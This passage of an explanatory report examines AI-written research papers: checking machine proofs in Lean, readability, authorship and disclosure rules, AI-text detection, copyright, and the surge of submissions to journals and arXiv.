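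This comparison is harder for some theorems than for others. One of OpenAI's most important results shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in part of the region where they could have been. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. The comparison is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that the company Axiom has formalized. Xena reports that its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not in Mathlib, and the post's author knew of nobody who had carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups.

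Some of OpenAI's Lean files prove less than the papers they accompany. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that every file proves its paper's main theorem, and the post's author suspects that the company published before finishing some formalizations. People hadn't finished checking the remaining files, but the author has no reason to think they will fail.

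Compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code was 13 million lines long. The author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Even with these chores, a person has far less to do than when checking a long proof line by line, and the work no longer requires a specialist. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives mathematicians who subscribe to a leading AI model instructions for verifying their own papers.

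### Correct but hard to read

Mathematicians were impressed by the results but often appalled by the writing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says they had thought one theorem was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognized one of their own favorite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions deeply creative.

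The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. OpenAI's model proved it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages in which Moshkovitz called the model's paper "impossible to read" without AI help and found many of its citations irrelevant or confusing. Moshkovitz had to ask Astra what one central construction achieved, and Astra pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper.

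Others had similar trouble. The mathematician Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, they would have thrown it away (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 2026, on the social network Mastodon). In another post, theHigherGeometer quotes a writer who said most of the papers were hard to read even for experts. The writer added that Claude had produced a clearer version of the Unique Games paper on request, and asked why OpenAI hadn't done this itself. OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases.

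A correct proof that nobody can follow still lets other mathematicians rely on the theorem, but they can't easily learn the method from it. Benjamin Friedman of the Université du Québec à Montréal argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean has checked it is basically an appeal to authority until you have studied the proof.

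### Does fluent prose hide errors?

Most model-written papers have the opposite fault, with smooth prose and errors that are hard to see. The Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, warns about proofs that look convincing but contain an almost invisible error, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

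Fluent writing may make errors harder to notice. When a person describes a method vaguely or clumsily, it is often because they haven't fully understood it, so experienced reviewers learn to look more closely at such passages. A model can describe a method just as smoothly when it has implemented it wrongly, so reviewers lose this warning sign and have to choose what to check in some other way.

The experimental evidence is indirect. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements, such as that a town is in a particular country, in colors that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. The experiment varied legibility rather than style, and the readers weren't experts looking for mistakes.

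Peer review failures don't settle the question either. Reviewers missed the overlap between training and test data in the AI Scientist's workshop paper, but they miss such things in human papers too. A proper test would be to plant the same errors in a polished and a clumsy version of one paper and have experts look for them, but nobody seems to have done this.

### What software can check

Looking up references is the most mature automatic check outside mathematics. A program can search for every title in a few databases within minutes, and a person then has to examine only the ones it can't find. However, about one in eleven of the references that the *Lancet* audit classed as fabricated probably wasn't, even after several filters. Tools can also give different results, as the two that screened the invented optics study for IEEE Access did.

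Checking that a paper's references exist takes so little effort that there is little excuse for skipping it. But an author can use the check to remove every fabricated reference without reading any of the real ones, so passing it is weaker evidence that the author read the sources.

Checking whether a source supports a sentence is harder to automate. A model can compare the two and flag doubtful cases, as Fan and colleagues had one do for deep research reports. The check requires the source's full text, and the model may misread that text in the same way as the model that wrote the sentence.

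Rerunning code, as Project APE does automatically, shows whether it works and produces the numbers in the paper. But a program with a mistake will usually repeat it. Rerunning The AI Scientist's code would have reproduced its results without revealing that the training and test data overlapped. To find an error like that, someone has to read the code, or rewrite the analysis from the methods section alone and check whether the results agree.

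Models are not obviously better than people at finding errors. The title of a study by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, gives its main result for teams judging whether social science findings could be reproduced. The models in that study are probably more than a year old, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so AI-led teams might do much better today.

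| Error | What software can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | search databases for the title | examine the titles it can't find |
| Reference that doesn't support the claim | have a model compare the claim with the source | read the source in doubtful cases |
| Wrong number | compare the text with the program's output | decide whether the program measures the right thing |
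| Code that doesn't match the text | rerun it, or have a second model rewrite it | read the code beside the methods section |
| Conclusion that outruns the results | have a model flag strong wording | judge what the evidence supports |
| Gap in a proof | check every step in Lean | compare the formal statement with the paper's |

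## Who counts as the author?

When a paper contains an error, editors and universities expect its authors to explain it. Nobody can hold a language model to account this way, so nearly every publisher refuses to list one as an author. But this rule doesn't settle whether the person who signs a model-written paper has done enough to be its author. Readers usually can't judge that for themselves, because authors rarely disclose their use of AI.

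### The four criteria

Many medical journals define authorship by the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* gives four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

1. They made a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analyzing or interpreting the data.
2. They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
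3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and to make sure that someone properly investigates any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

People who meet only some of these criteria belong in the acknowledgments. ICMJE gives writing assistance and proofreading as examples of work that doesn't by itself make someone an author.

A model can arguably meet the criteria for contribution and drafting. Zochi, for example, designed and tested the method in its ACL paper and wrote most of the text.

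Whether a model can approve a manuscript is more doubtful. It can write a sentence of approval, but if it objects, the user can run it again until it agrees. A human co-author who objects can take their name off the paper or write to the editor.

Language models most clearly fail the accountability requirement for authorship. If a reader notices in 2029 that a table in a 2026 paper can't be right, a human author can look up the old records, explain their decisions to a university committee and lose their job if they cheated. The developer may have retired the model by then, and a new session would have no record of the project unless someone had kept the logs. No penalty would affect the model anyway. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, also points out that a model is not a legal entity, so it can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright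 and license agreements.

Accountability for a paper means answering questions about it and accepting the consequences if the answers are wrong. A model can answer questions, sometimes better than a human co-author could. For example, when Moshkovitz couldn't follow the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Astra explained the central construction. But a model's legal and social position prevents it from accepting the consequences, and better work wouldn't change that. A company can accept them, as OpenAI did when it took responsibility for Astra's results, but then the company is accountable rather than the model.

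### Answering for the work and getting the credit

There are two main arguments about who should be an author. The accountability argument is that an author must be able to answer for the work. Springer's earlier guidelines, reproduced in *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave this reason for excluding models. The contribution argument is that credit should go to whoever did the work. The two arguments usually lead to the same authors, but they can lead to different ones when a model writes the paper.

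Imagine a sleep researcher who spends two years collecting data from 300 patients. A model then chooses the statistical method, runs the analysis and writes the paper in an afternoon. The researcher reads it, changes a few words and signs it.

Under the accountability argument, a researcher can count as the author without having written a sentence, as long as they can answer questions about the work. For example, a researcher who went through the code can explain why the analysis leaves out 14 patients. A researcher who only read the paper would be taking responsibility for an analysis they don't understand.

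On the contribution argument, the researcher deserves credit for the data, which took far longer than anything else. But readers normally credit a sole author with the analysis and the argument too, so a hiring committee might prefer this researcher to a rival who did all three. Unless a note explains what the model did, the byline is misleading, however carefully the researcher checked the paper.

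Neither accountability nor contribution is enough by itself to decide authorship. If only accountability mattered, a professor could become the author of any number of machine-made papers by hiring enough people to check them. Judged by contribution alone, the model would seem to belong on the byline, as at Agents4Science. Researchers don't list statistical software as an author, although it does calculations that would take a person months. But readers know that software did the arithmetic, and they don't yet assume that the argument came from software too.

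*Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini et al., 2025) argues that the credit due to machines for helping with writing is already becoming too small to need recognition. That may be right about prose, but the argument is much weaker when a model chose the analysis.

ICMJE's criteria combine accountability and contribution. The table applies them to the sleep paper.

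| Criterion | The model | Researcher who changes a few words | Researcher who checks the analysis and revises the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the research | arguably yes | yes, the data | yes |
| Drafting or critical review | yes | probably not | yes |
| Final approval | no | yes | yes |
| Accountability | no | in name only | yes |

If the researcher changes only a few words, nobody meets all four ICMJE criteria for authorship. The paper has no legitimate author, and a journal that follows ICMJE has no good reason to publish it, but the journal would probably never find out. ICMJE leaves authors to decide who qualifies and doesn't want editors to arbitrate.

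A researcher who works with a model instead of a co-author also has to answer for more of the paper. ICMJE expects co-authors to know who was responsible for which part and to have confidence in one another's integrity, so a doctor can reasonably rely on a statistician. A model can't share responsibility, so a sleep researcher who uses one for the statistics has to answer alone for methods they may never have studied.

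### What ghostwriting showed

Medicine faced a similar problem when drug companies paid writers to prepare papers that academics then signed. A well-documented case is Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which the company withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2008, Joseph Ross and colleagues reported, from internal documents that had emerged in lawsuits, that Merck's employees and the publishing companies it hired had prepared manuscripts. Merck had then recruited academics as authors, often in first or second place. Only 36 of 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author.

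The sleep researcher has a better claim to authorship than an academic who only lent their name to a finished review, because the researcher collected the data. But the two may be equally badly placed to take responsibility for their papers, since neither could necessarily explain how the work reached its conclusions.

Lawyers could question human ghostwriters, though, and read their emails. Conversations with a chatbot are easier to lose, and many researchers keep no record of them. Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,600 researchers in which only 36 percent recorded their AI use.

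After the ghostwriting scandals, journals still allowed professional medical writers, but asked authors to name the writer and the sponsor in the acknowledgments and to do the intellectual work themselves. Treating a model's prose the same way would be consistent. Secret use of a model may be less harmful in one respect, because the worst thing about ghostwriting was the hidden commercial interest, and a model has nothing to gain from a drug's sales. However, a model may cover a gap in the reasoning with a plausible sentence, whereas a good medical writer will usually ask the researchers about it.

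### Is writing part of thinking?

Some researchers object to model-written papers even when the authors fully disclose the model's role. They argue that people work out what they think by writing, so someone who didn't write a paper may not understand it. Suppose a sleep researcher writes, "Patients who slept badly recovered more slowly." While trying to explain why in the next sentence, the researcher may notice that pain could have caused both the bad sleep and the slow recovery, and go back to the data. If a model writes both sentences, the researcher may never think of that explanation.

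Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace in *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI makes articles sound better but "the underlying argument isn't quite there". An open letter to Dutch universities, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), claims that using AI harms students' ability to write and think for themselves.

The usual reply is that many legitimate authors never draft anything. ICMJE accepts critical review in place of drafting, and most authors on a large project may only comment on a text that one or two people wrote. Researchers also think while they design experiments, give talks and argue with colleagues. For someone who reasons in Chinese or Portuguese, much of the effort of writing a paper in English has little to do with the argument.

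This reply is convincing for people who know the work well, but weaker for someone working alone with a model, who has no co-author to find the gaps. Fluent prose can also make people think they understand more than they do, as the LessWrong commenter found when dictating notes for Claude to turn into posts.

The experimental evidence mostly comes from students. In 2020 Steve Graham, Sharlene Kiuhara and Meade MacKay combined 56 experiments in which some school students wrote about what they were learning in science, social studies or mathematics and others did not. Writing improved learning by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. So writing helps people understand, but the effect is modest, and these students were learning established facts.

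In a 2024 study by Matthias Stadler and colleagues, 91 university students researched whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. Those who used ChatGPT found the task easier than those who used a search engine, but they gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. In a 2025 study led by Nataliya Kosmyna at MIT, 54 people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Afterwards, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. However, someone can forget an essay's wording and still understand its argument.

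A researcher who has spent two years on a study knows far more about it than these students knew about their topics, so the effect might be much smaller. A trial could test this by randomly assigning researchers to write up their own results with or without a model, then having specialists question them a month later. No one seems to have done this. Journals could still ask authors a few questions by phone, much as examiners do in a doctoral defense. This would test accountability directly, whether or not writing is part of thinking, but it would take a lot of editors' time.

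### What publishers allow

Publishers generally agree that AI cannot be an author and that its use must be disclosed, but they agree on little else. Blake (2026), in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*, cites a tracker of 50 policies from publishers and scholarly societies, current in autumn 2026. Of these, 46 rule out AI authors and 45 require disclosure. COPE opposed AI authorship in 2023, and Cambridge University Press banned it the same year.

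ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Authors should describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, the description belongs in the acknowledgments if AI helped with the writing, and in the methods if it collected or analyzed data or made figures. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that hiding AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. According to Blake, in August 2025 COPE made undisclosed AI use grounds for retraction.

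Publishers disagree more about which uses are acceptable. China Science Daily, a Chinese newspaper, reports that Springer Nature updated its policy in September 2026 and now sorts uses of AI by risk. Polishing the language and cleaning data carry limited risk. Suggesting methods, finding patterns in the data and helping to interpret results need closer human oversight and more transparency. The policy still forbids using AI to generate a paper's conclusions, so the sleep paper would break the rules even if the researcher disclosed everything. According to Blake, Elsevier wants a separate AI declaration before the references and bans AI-generated images of primary research.

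Publishers have different rules even for authors who only want help with grammar. University of Illinois Press' *AI Policy* requires disclosure of any generative AI use, including editing, translation and building a bibliography. Oxford University Press asks about "significant" use, which probably excludes a grammar check. These differences may help explain why 74 percent of the researchers in the Oxford survey were unclear about what to disclose.

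Researchers have made two opposite proposals for clearing this up. Hosseini and colleagues used to favor mandatory disclosure of writing help but now think it should be voluntary. They argue that authors can't accurately separate their own words from a model's, and that disclosure could increase bias against non-native English speakers. Alex Glynn, who collects suspected cases of undisclosed AI use in journals, would instead remove the exemptions from disclosure. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Glynn objects to exempting "light editing" because it has no clear boundary. A sensible compromise might be to leave disclosure of wording help to the author's discretion but always require it when a model chose the method, ran the analysis or drafted the argument, since readers credit authors for that work.

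More than 30 international relations journals have signed a joint statement, IA over AI (2026), short for "Intellectual Authorship over Artificial Intelligence". They promise to value human intellectual labor over AI in the work they accept.

Seven presses led by Cambridge and Bristol launched the broader University Press Charter in November 2026. According to Society for Scholarly Publishing's *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (2026), signatories commit to putting quality above volume, being more open about publishing costs and keeping human judgment at the center of AI. That press release reports 108 publishers from 26 countries, while Association of University Presses' *AUPresses Welcomes Announcement of University Press Charter* (2026) reports 138 from 31.

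The charter's published commitments include no rule about who counts as an author, so each press still has to write its own. The founders' planned talks may matter more. Albanese (2026), in *Facing Uncertainty, University Press 'Charter' Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing*, reports that several British presses want to discuss the future of scholarly publishing with funders, universities and policymakers, who largely decide how much researchers gain from publishing more.

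### How often authors disclose

Very few authors disclose AI use in their papers. The main evidence is He and Bu's (2025) study of 5,114 leading journals, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, which PNAS published in February 2026. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

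He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, or about 0.1 percent, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. They estimate that AI use in that quarter was about 40 times what was disclosed.

The 0.1 percent understates the share of AI users who were honest about it, because the 75,172 papers include many by people who used no AI. The factor of 40 is a better guide to that share, but it is also rough. Multiplying 0.43 percent by 40 gives about 17 percent, which appears to be the share of text written by AI, not the share of papers that used it. If a typical user had a model write half of the text, about 34 percent of papers would contain some AI writing, and the factor would be 80.

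Disclosure may also be more common than He and Bu found. They counted statements in the methods and acknowledgments, so they could have missed some in separate declarations, cover letters or submission forms. Their data also stop in early 2025, before many of today's rules existed.

The policies seem to have made little difference. AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. About 70 percent of all journals had a policy, and about two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in those journals, which is roughly what one would expect if policies had no effect on disclosure. But He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers they studied.

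Authors have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. In the Oxford survey, 44 percent worried that disclosure would harm how others see their work, and one respondent tried to make their AI use undetectable because they weren't sure what to disclose. The fear is reasonable, since people in the Michigan study liked the same creative writing less when they thought AI had helped with it. Under the current rules, authors can usually avoid this risk by hiding their AI use.

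### Detecting AI writing

The most reliable evidence of undisclosed language model use is text left in by mistake, such as a chatbot's reply. Without such evidence, editors and researchers depend on statistics, which work much better on thousands of papers than on one.

He and Bu used a method that estimates the share of AI writing in a large collection of text. For example, if a word appears in 1 percent of sentences by people, 6 percent of sentences by models and 2 percent of sentences in new papers, the share of AI sentences, α, satisfies 0.02 = (1 − α) × 0.01 + α × 0.06, so α is 20 percent. The real method combines many words and finds the α that best fits all of them. It can't show which papers used AI, or whether a model wrote a paragraph or only polished it. He and Bu acknowledge that formulaic technical prose and the phrasing of non-native English writers can produce false positives.

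Detecting AI use in a single text is harder. Many early detectors flagged text whose words were too predictable to a language model. People writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which are also predictable. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese test-takers, all written without AI. On average, the detectors labeled 61 percent of them as AI-written, compared with about 5 percent of essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the Chinese test-takers' essays, the rate fell to about 12 percent.

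Newer detectors learn from large collections of human and AI text and make far fewer mistakes. In a 2025 test by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago, the detector Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. But the test used texts such as news, reviews and résumés, so it doesn't show how well Pangram works on journal articles by second-language writers. Pangram may also miss text from a model trained to sound human. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a detector usually missed text from the fine-tuned models.

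In *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), Richard She of Nanyang Technological University ran the AI detector Pangram on thousands of biomedical articles. It classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4 percent of those from 2025. Counting articles with only one flagged passage could inflate the figure. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human passage in 1,000, a human-written paper with 50 passages would have about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). But it flagged very little text in earlier papers, which suggests that false alarms were rare.

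A detector with a small error rate can still harm many people. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which a model wrote 200. A detector that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will flag 190 correctly and 8 wrongly. If it wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, as might happen at a journal whose authors mostly write in a second language, it will make 80 false accusations, about 30 percent of all its flags. According to Blake, the US Office of Research Integrity advised in August 2026 that a detector's result should not be the only basis for a finding of misconduct.

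### Copyright

Copyright law defines an author differently from the ICMJE. Under the ICMJE's criteria, a person who collects data can be an author of a paper without owning any of its words, which may belong to a ghostwriter (or their employer) who doesn't qualify as an author.

In the United States, only works with a human author can be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with an AI system as its author, and the US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not generally give a person enough control over the output to make them its author. People keep the rights to any of their own wording that survives in the output, and they can own their creative changes or arrangements.

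Under these principles, the sleep researcher would probably own very little of the paper. Copyright doesn't protect the data, which are facts, and changing a few words is unlikely to be enough to earn protection. A researcher who wrote a full draft and had a model polish it would have a much stronger claim to copyright.

Journals normally ask authors to transfer their copyright or grant a license, but authors can't do either for text that nobody owns. Anyone in the United States could legally reprint such text. Publishing it as one's own work would still be plagiarism, because academic rules on plagiarism don't depend on copyright.

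The answer might be different under British law. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author and treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating them as the author. The sleep researcher could plausibly qualify, although the British government has considered abolishing this protection.

A model can also reproduce someone else's protected text. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes the model's users responsible for checking for plagiarism, citing the right sources and getting any permission they need.

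## What has cheap writing done to journals and preprint servers?

Researchers who start writing with a model tend to post more papers, about 36 to 60 percent more in the largest study so far. Editors can also judge less from a paper's prose than they used to, because weak papers now read as smoothly as strong ones. Some conferences and preprint servers receive more manuscripts than their volunteers can handle, and several have begun to limit who may submit and how often. The same models have helped many scientists who don't speak English as their first language.

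### Output after researchers start using a model

For a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected over 2 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

To find out who had used a model, they used word frequencies to estimate the share of sentences in each abstract that a model had written, much as He and Bu did for large collections of papers. For reference texts, they sampled 2,000 abstracts a month from each server for January to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They counted a preprint as model-assisted if it appeared after December 2022 and its estimated share was above 10 percent. They chose that threshold because abstracts above it became more common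 after ChatGPT's release, while abstracts below it became less common.

Kusumegi and colleagues then followed 505,350 researchers who had posted at least four works between 2018 and 2021. A researcher became an "adopter" in the month of their first model-assisted preprint. The team compared how adopters' monthly output changed after that date with the change among researchers who never posted such a preprint, each of whom was given a random start month. On arXiv they left out the main AI subfields, which were growing very quickly anyway.

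| Server | Rise in output, all adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 43.0% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | between 23.7% and 46.2% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

### Why the rise is only a correlation

Language models may not have caused all of this increase. Researchers chose whether to use them, and those who started in 2023 may have been about to publish more anyway, perhaps because they had just finished a large project or hired students. Comparing authors with their own earlier output controls for lasting differences between people, but not for a busy period that happened to begin at the same time.

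The method of identifying adopters makes this worse, because people who post more papers have more chances to be wrongly flagged. If the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of abstracts, an author with ten preprints would have a 40 percent chance of being counted as an adopter by mistake, compared with 10 percent for an author with two. Also, an adopter's start month always contains a paper, while a comparison author's randomly assigned start month may contain none.

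Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that productivity may affect when researchers adopt a model. They also can't tell which co-author used the model, and they probably miss people who edit its text heavily. Those people end up in the comparison group, which would make the measured gain too small. The increase remained when the team tried other detection methods and thresholds, although its size changed.

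The data end in June 2024, before deep research systems and most of today's agents. In a slightly newer study, from 2025, the economists Dragan Filimonovic, Christian Rutzer and Conny Wunsch estimated that social and behavioral scientists who used AI published about 15 percent more in 2023 and 36 percent more in 2024 than similar non-users, in journals with slightly higher impact factors. They also had to infer AI use from the text, so their study has the same basic weakness. No one seems to have published a comparable estimate for 2026, when a model can do the analysis as well as the writing.

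### Complex prose used to go with better papers

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether an abstract's style still predicts a paper's success. They measured writing complexity with a reversed version of the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

Higher scores mean more complex text. An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about −21, while one with 15 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about −56. The study's measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

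Preprints with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of language model use, but less likely if they were model-assisted. This reversal appeared on all three servers. It also appeared when the team replaced the Flesch score with counts of promotional words or of a type of clause that models overuse (such as "revealing a new pattern").

Publication by June 2024 is a rough measure, since a preprint posted that May had only a few weeks to get into a journal. The team adjusted for the month of posting, and they also found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 ICLR conference.

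Complex wording probably doesn't cause rejections by itself. More likely, authors with weaker results or less knowledge of the subject left more of the text to the model and edited it less. The Flesch score doesn't measure whether a sentence is clear, so the study is better evidence about dense, technical-sounding prose than about good writing.

### Why polish stopped being a signal

Polished writing used to help reviewers judge papers because it took effort to produce, especially for people who didn't understand their own work. Language models have removed most of that effort, whether or not authors understand their work.

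Suppose half of all manuscripts are strong, and that 80 percent of the strong ones and 30 percent of the weak ones are well polished. A polished manuscript then has a 73 percent chance of being strong (0.40/0.55). If models raise both figures to 95 percent, the chance falls to 50 percent, the same as for a manuscript picked at random. If weak authors rely on models more, so that 95 percent of weak papers are polished but only 80 percent of strong ones, the chance is 46 percent, and polish becomes a slight sign that a paper is weak, as in the data of Kusumegi and colleagues.

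These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the change takes more of editors' time. Editors could once sort manuscripts roughly by glancing at the prose, but now someone has to read the methods.

Faster writing also changes which papers people write. For example, if a researcher thinks a publication is worth 200 hours of work and needs 60 hours to write up a minor result, writing it up makes sense only if the chance of acceptance is above 30 percent. If a model cuts the work to 6 hours, a 3 percent chance is enough. Some of the extra papers will be valuable, such as failed replications that would otherwise have gone unpublished. But many will be papers that their authors expect to be rejected, and editors and reviewers will do most of the work of evaluating them.

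### Conferences and formulaic papers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, compared with about 13,000 a year earlier. Part of the growth must come from the many more people and much more money that AI research has attracted. Nobody knows how many of the papers would exist without language models.

The effect of low-effort writing is easier to see in papers that follow a formula. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large American dataset that anyone can download, contains hundreds of measurements on each participant, from blood vitamin levels to symptoms of depression. An author can pick one measurement and one disease, run a standard regression and report that the two are associated. Changing the measurement or the disease gives another paper with almost the same text.

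In 2025, Tulsi Suchak, Matt Spick and colleagues at the University of Surrey found 341 of these papers in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The increase began before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, so language models can't be the only cause. Paper mills and software that makes the data easier to download probably contributed too.

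Many of the results are likely to be false. With 100 measurements and 50 diseases, there are 5,000 possible papers, and about 250 would show a statistically significant link by chance alone at the usual 5 percent level. A paper that reports one such link looks fine because its readers can't see the other tests. Suchak and colleagues checked 28 papers on depression and found that only 13 of the links remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

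Several publishers now screen for this kind of paper. Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, has rejected more than 12,000 formulaic papers based on public datasets. That is far more than the 341 published papers, partly because Frontiers also counted papers based on other datasets. The rejections also give some idea of how much work editors do on manuscripts that readers never see.

### What authors gain

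In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, researchers who probably write in a second language gained the most. They had more to gain because writing in English had been harder for them. In a 2023 survey of 908 environmental scientists by Tatsuya Amano and colleagues, some groups of non-native speakers needed about 50 percent more time to write a paper than native speakers. Non-native speakers were also about two and a half times as likely to report a rejection because of their English.

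A biologist in Seoul who once spent three extra weeks on the English of each paper, or paid an editing company, can now have a model correct a draft in minutes. The experiments are no better or worse, but reviewers are less likely to mistake awkward sentences for careless work. Polished English was always an unfair signal of careful research, because it depended partly on where the writer grew up.

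The evidence for this benefit is indirect because the study inferred people's language from their names and workplaces. The name-sorting software is right about 85 percent of the time, and a person with a Chinese name may have grown up in California. Such errors make the groups look more alike, so the true gap in gains could be larger than the measured one.

Models may also broaden what researchers read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3 percent more often, relative to people who came from Google. They also opened papers that were about two months newer. After adopting models, researchers cited books more often in their own papers, along with newer and slightly less famous work. In Min's *Scientists are publishing more than ever with AI*, Kusumegi suggests that this "might be driving more creative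 ideas". However, a model can also add books the author has never opened to a reference list.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing may rely more on authors' reputations and universities, which would hurt many of the newcomers whom models have helped.

Free machine translation has also led to a new requirement for authors who don't write in English. Since February 2026, arXiv has required a full English version of every paper, whereas before it required only an English abstract. Non-English papers make up about 1 percent of submissions, according to Physics Today. arXiv accepts automated translations, so the extra work is small, but authors are responsible for a text they may not be able to check. The mathematician Idrissi calls the rule a soft ban on publishing in other languages and objects to arXiv's casual attitude to translation quality.

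### arXiv's first restrictions

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is growth of about 10 percent a year over the first eight years and 40 percent a year over the next two. At the earlier rate, the September 2026 total would have been about 24,700.

Cutts reports in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (2026) that about 300 volunteer moderators check that submissions meet minimum standards. The September total averages around 135 papers per moderator, or six every working day. Moderators don't review papers in detail, but they have to look at each one long enough to tell real research from an imitation.

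arXiv first restricted the kinds of paper that are easiest to generate. In *Attention Authors* (2025), posted on October 31, its computer science section announced that review articles and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) must pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors can post them. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and it complained that most were little more than annotated bibliographies. A post by HKUST Library, at a university in Hong Kong, quotes its explanation that models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new results.

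arXiv's rule is narrower than some early reports suggested. 404 Media, a technology news site, corrected an article that gave the impression that arXiv was refusing all computer science papers still under review. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement, because moderators had always had discretion over whether to accept reviews and position papers. Still, a useful survey may now reach readers a year later than before, and the job of checking it moves to journals and conferences that are also short of reviewers.

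In January 2026, arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, a university email address was enough. Library Learning Space (2026) quotes a report in which Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, links the rule to a growing number of fraudulent submissions. The rule could be a real obstacle for someone at a university where nobody has posted on arXiv, though a doctoral student with a well-known supervisor will hardly notice it.

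Some smaller servers went further. OSF Preprints, a general server run by the Center for Open Science, paused submissions indefinitely in August 2025, according to Cutts. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy. The policy, released in March, is meant to reduce the volume of model-written text. The announcement, excerpted by the librarian Price (2026), refers people with such work to aiXiv, a server that accepts papers written by models.

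### The one-year ban

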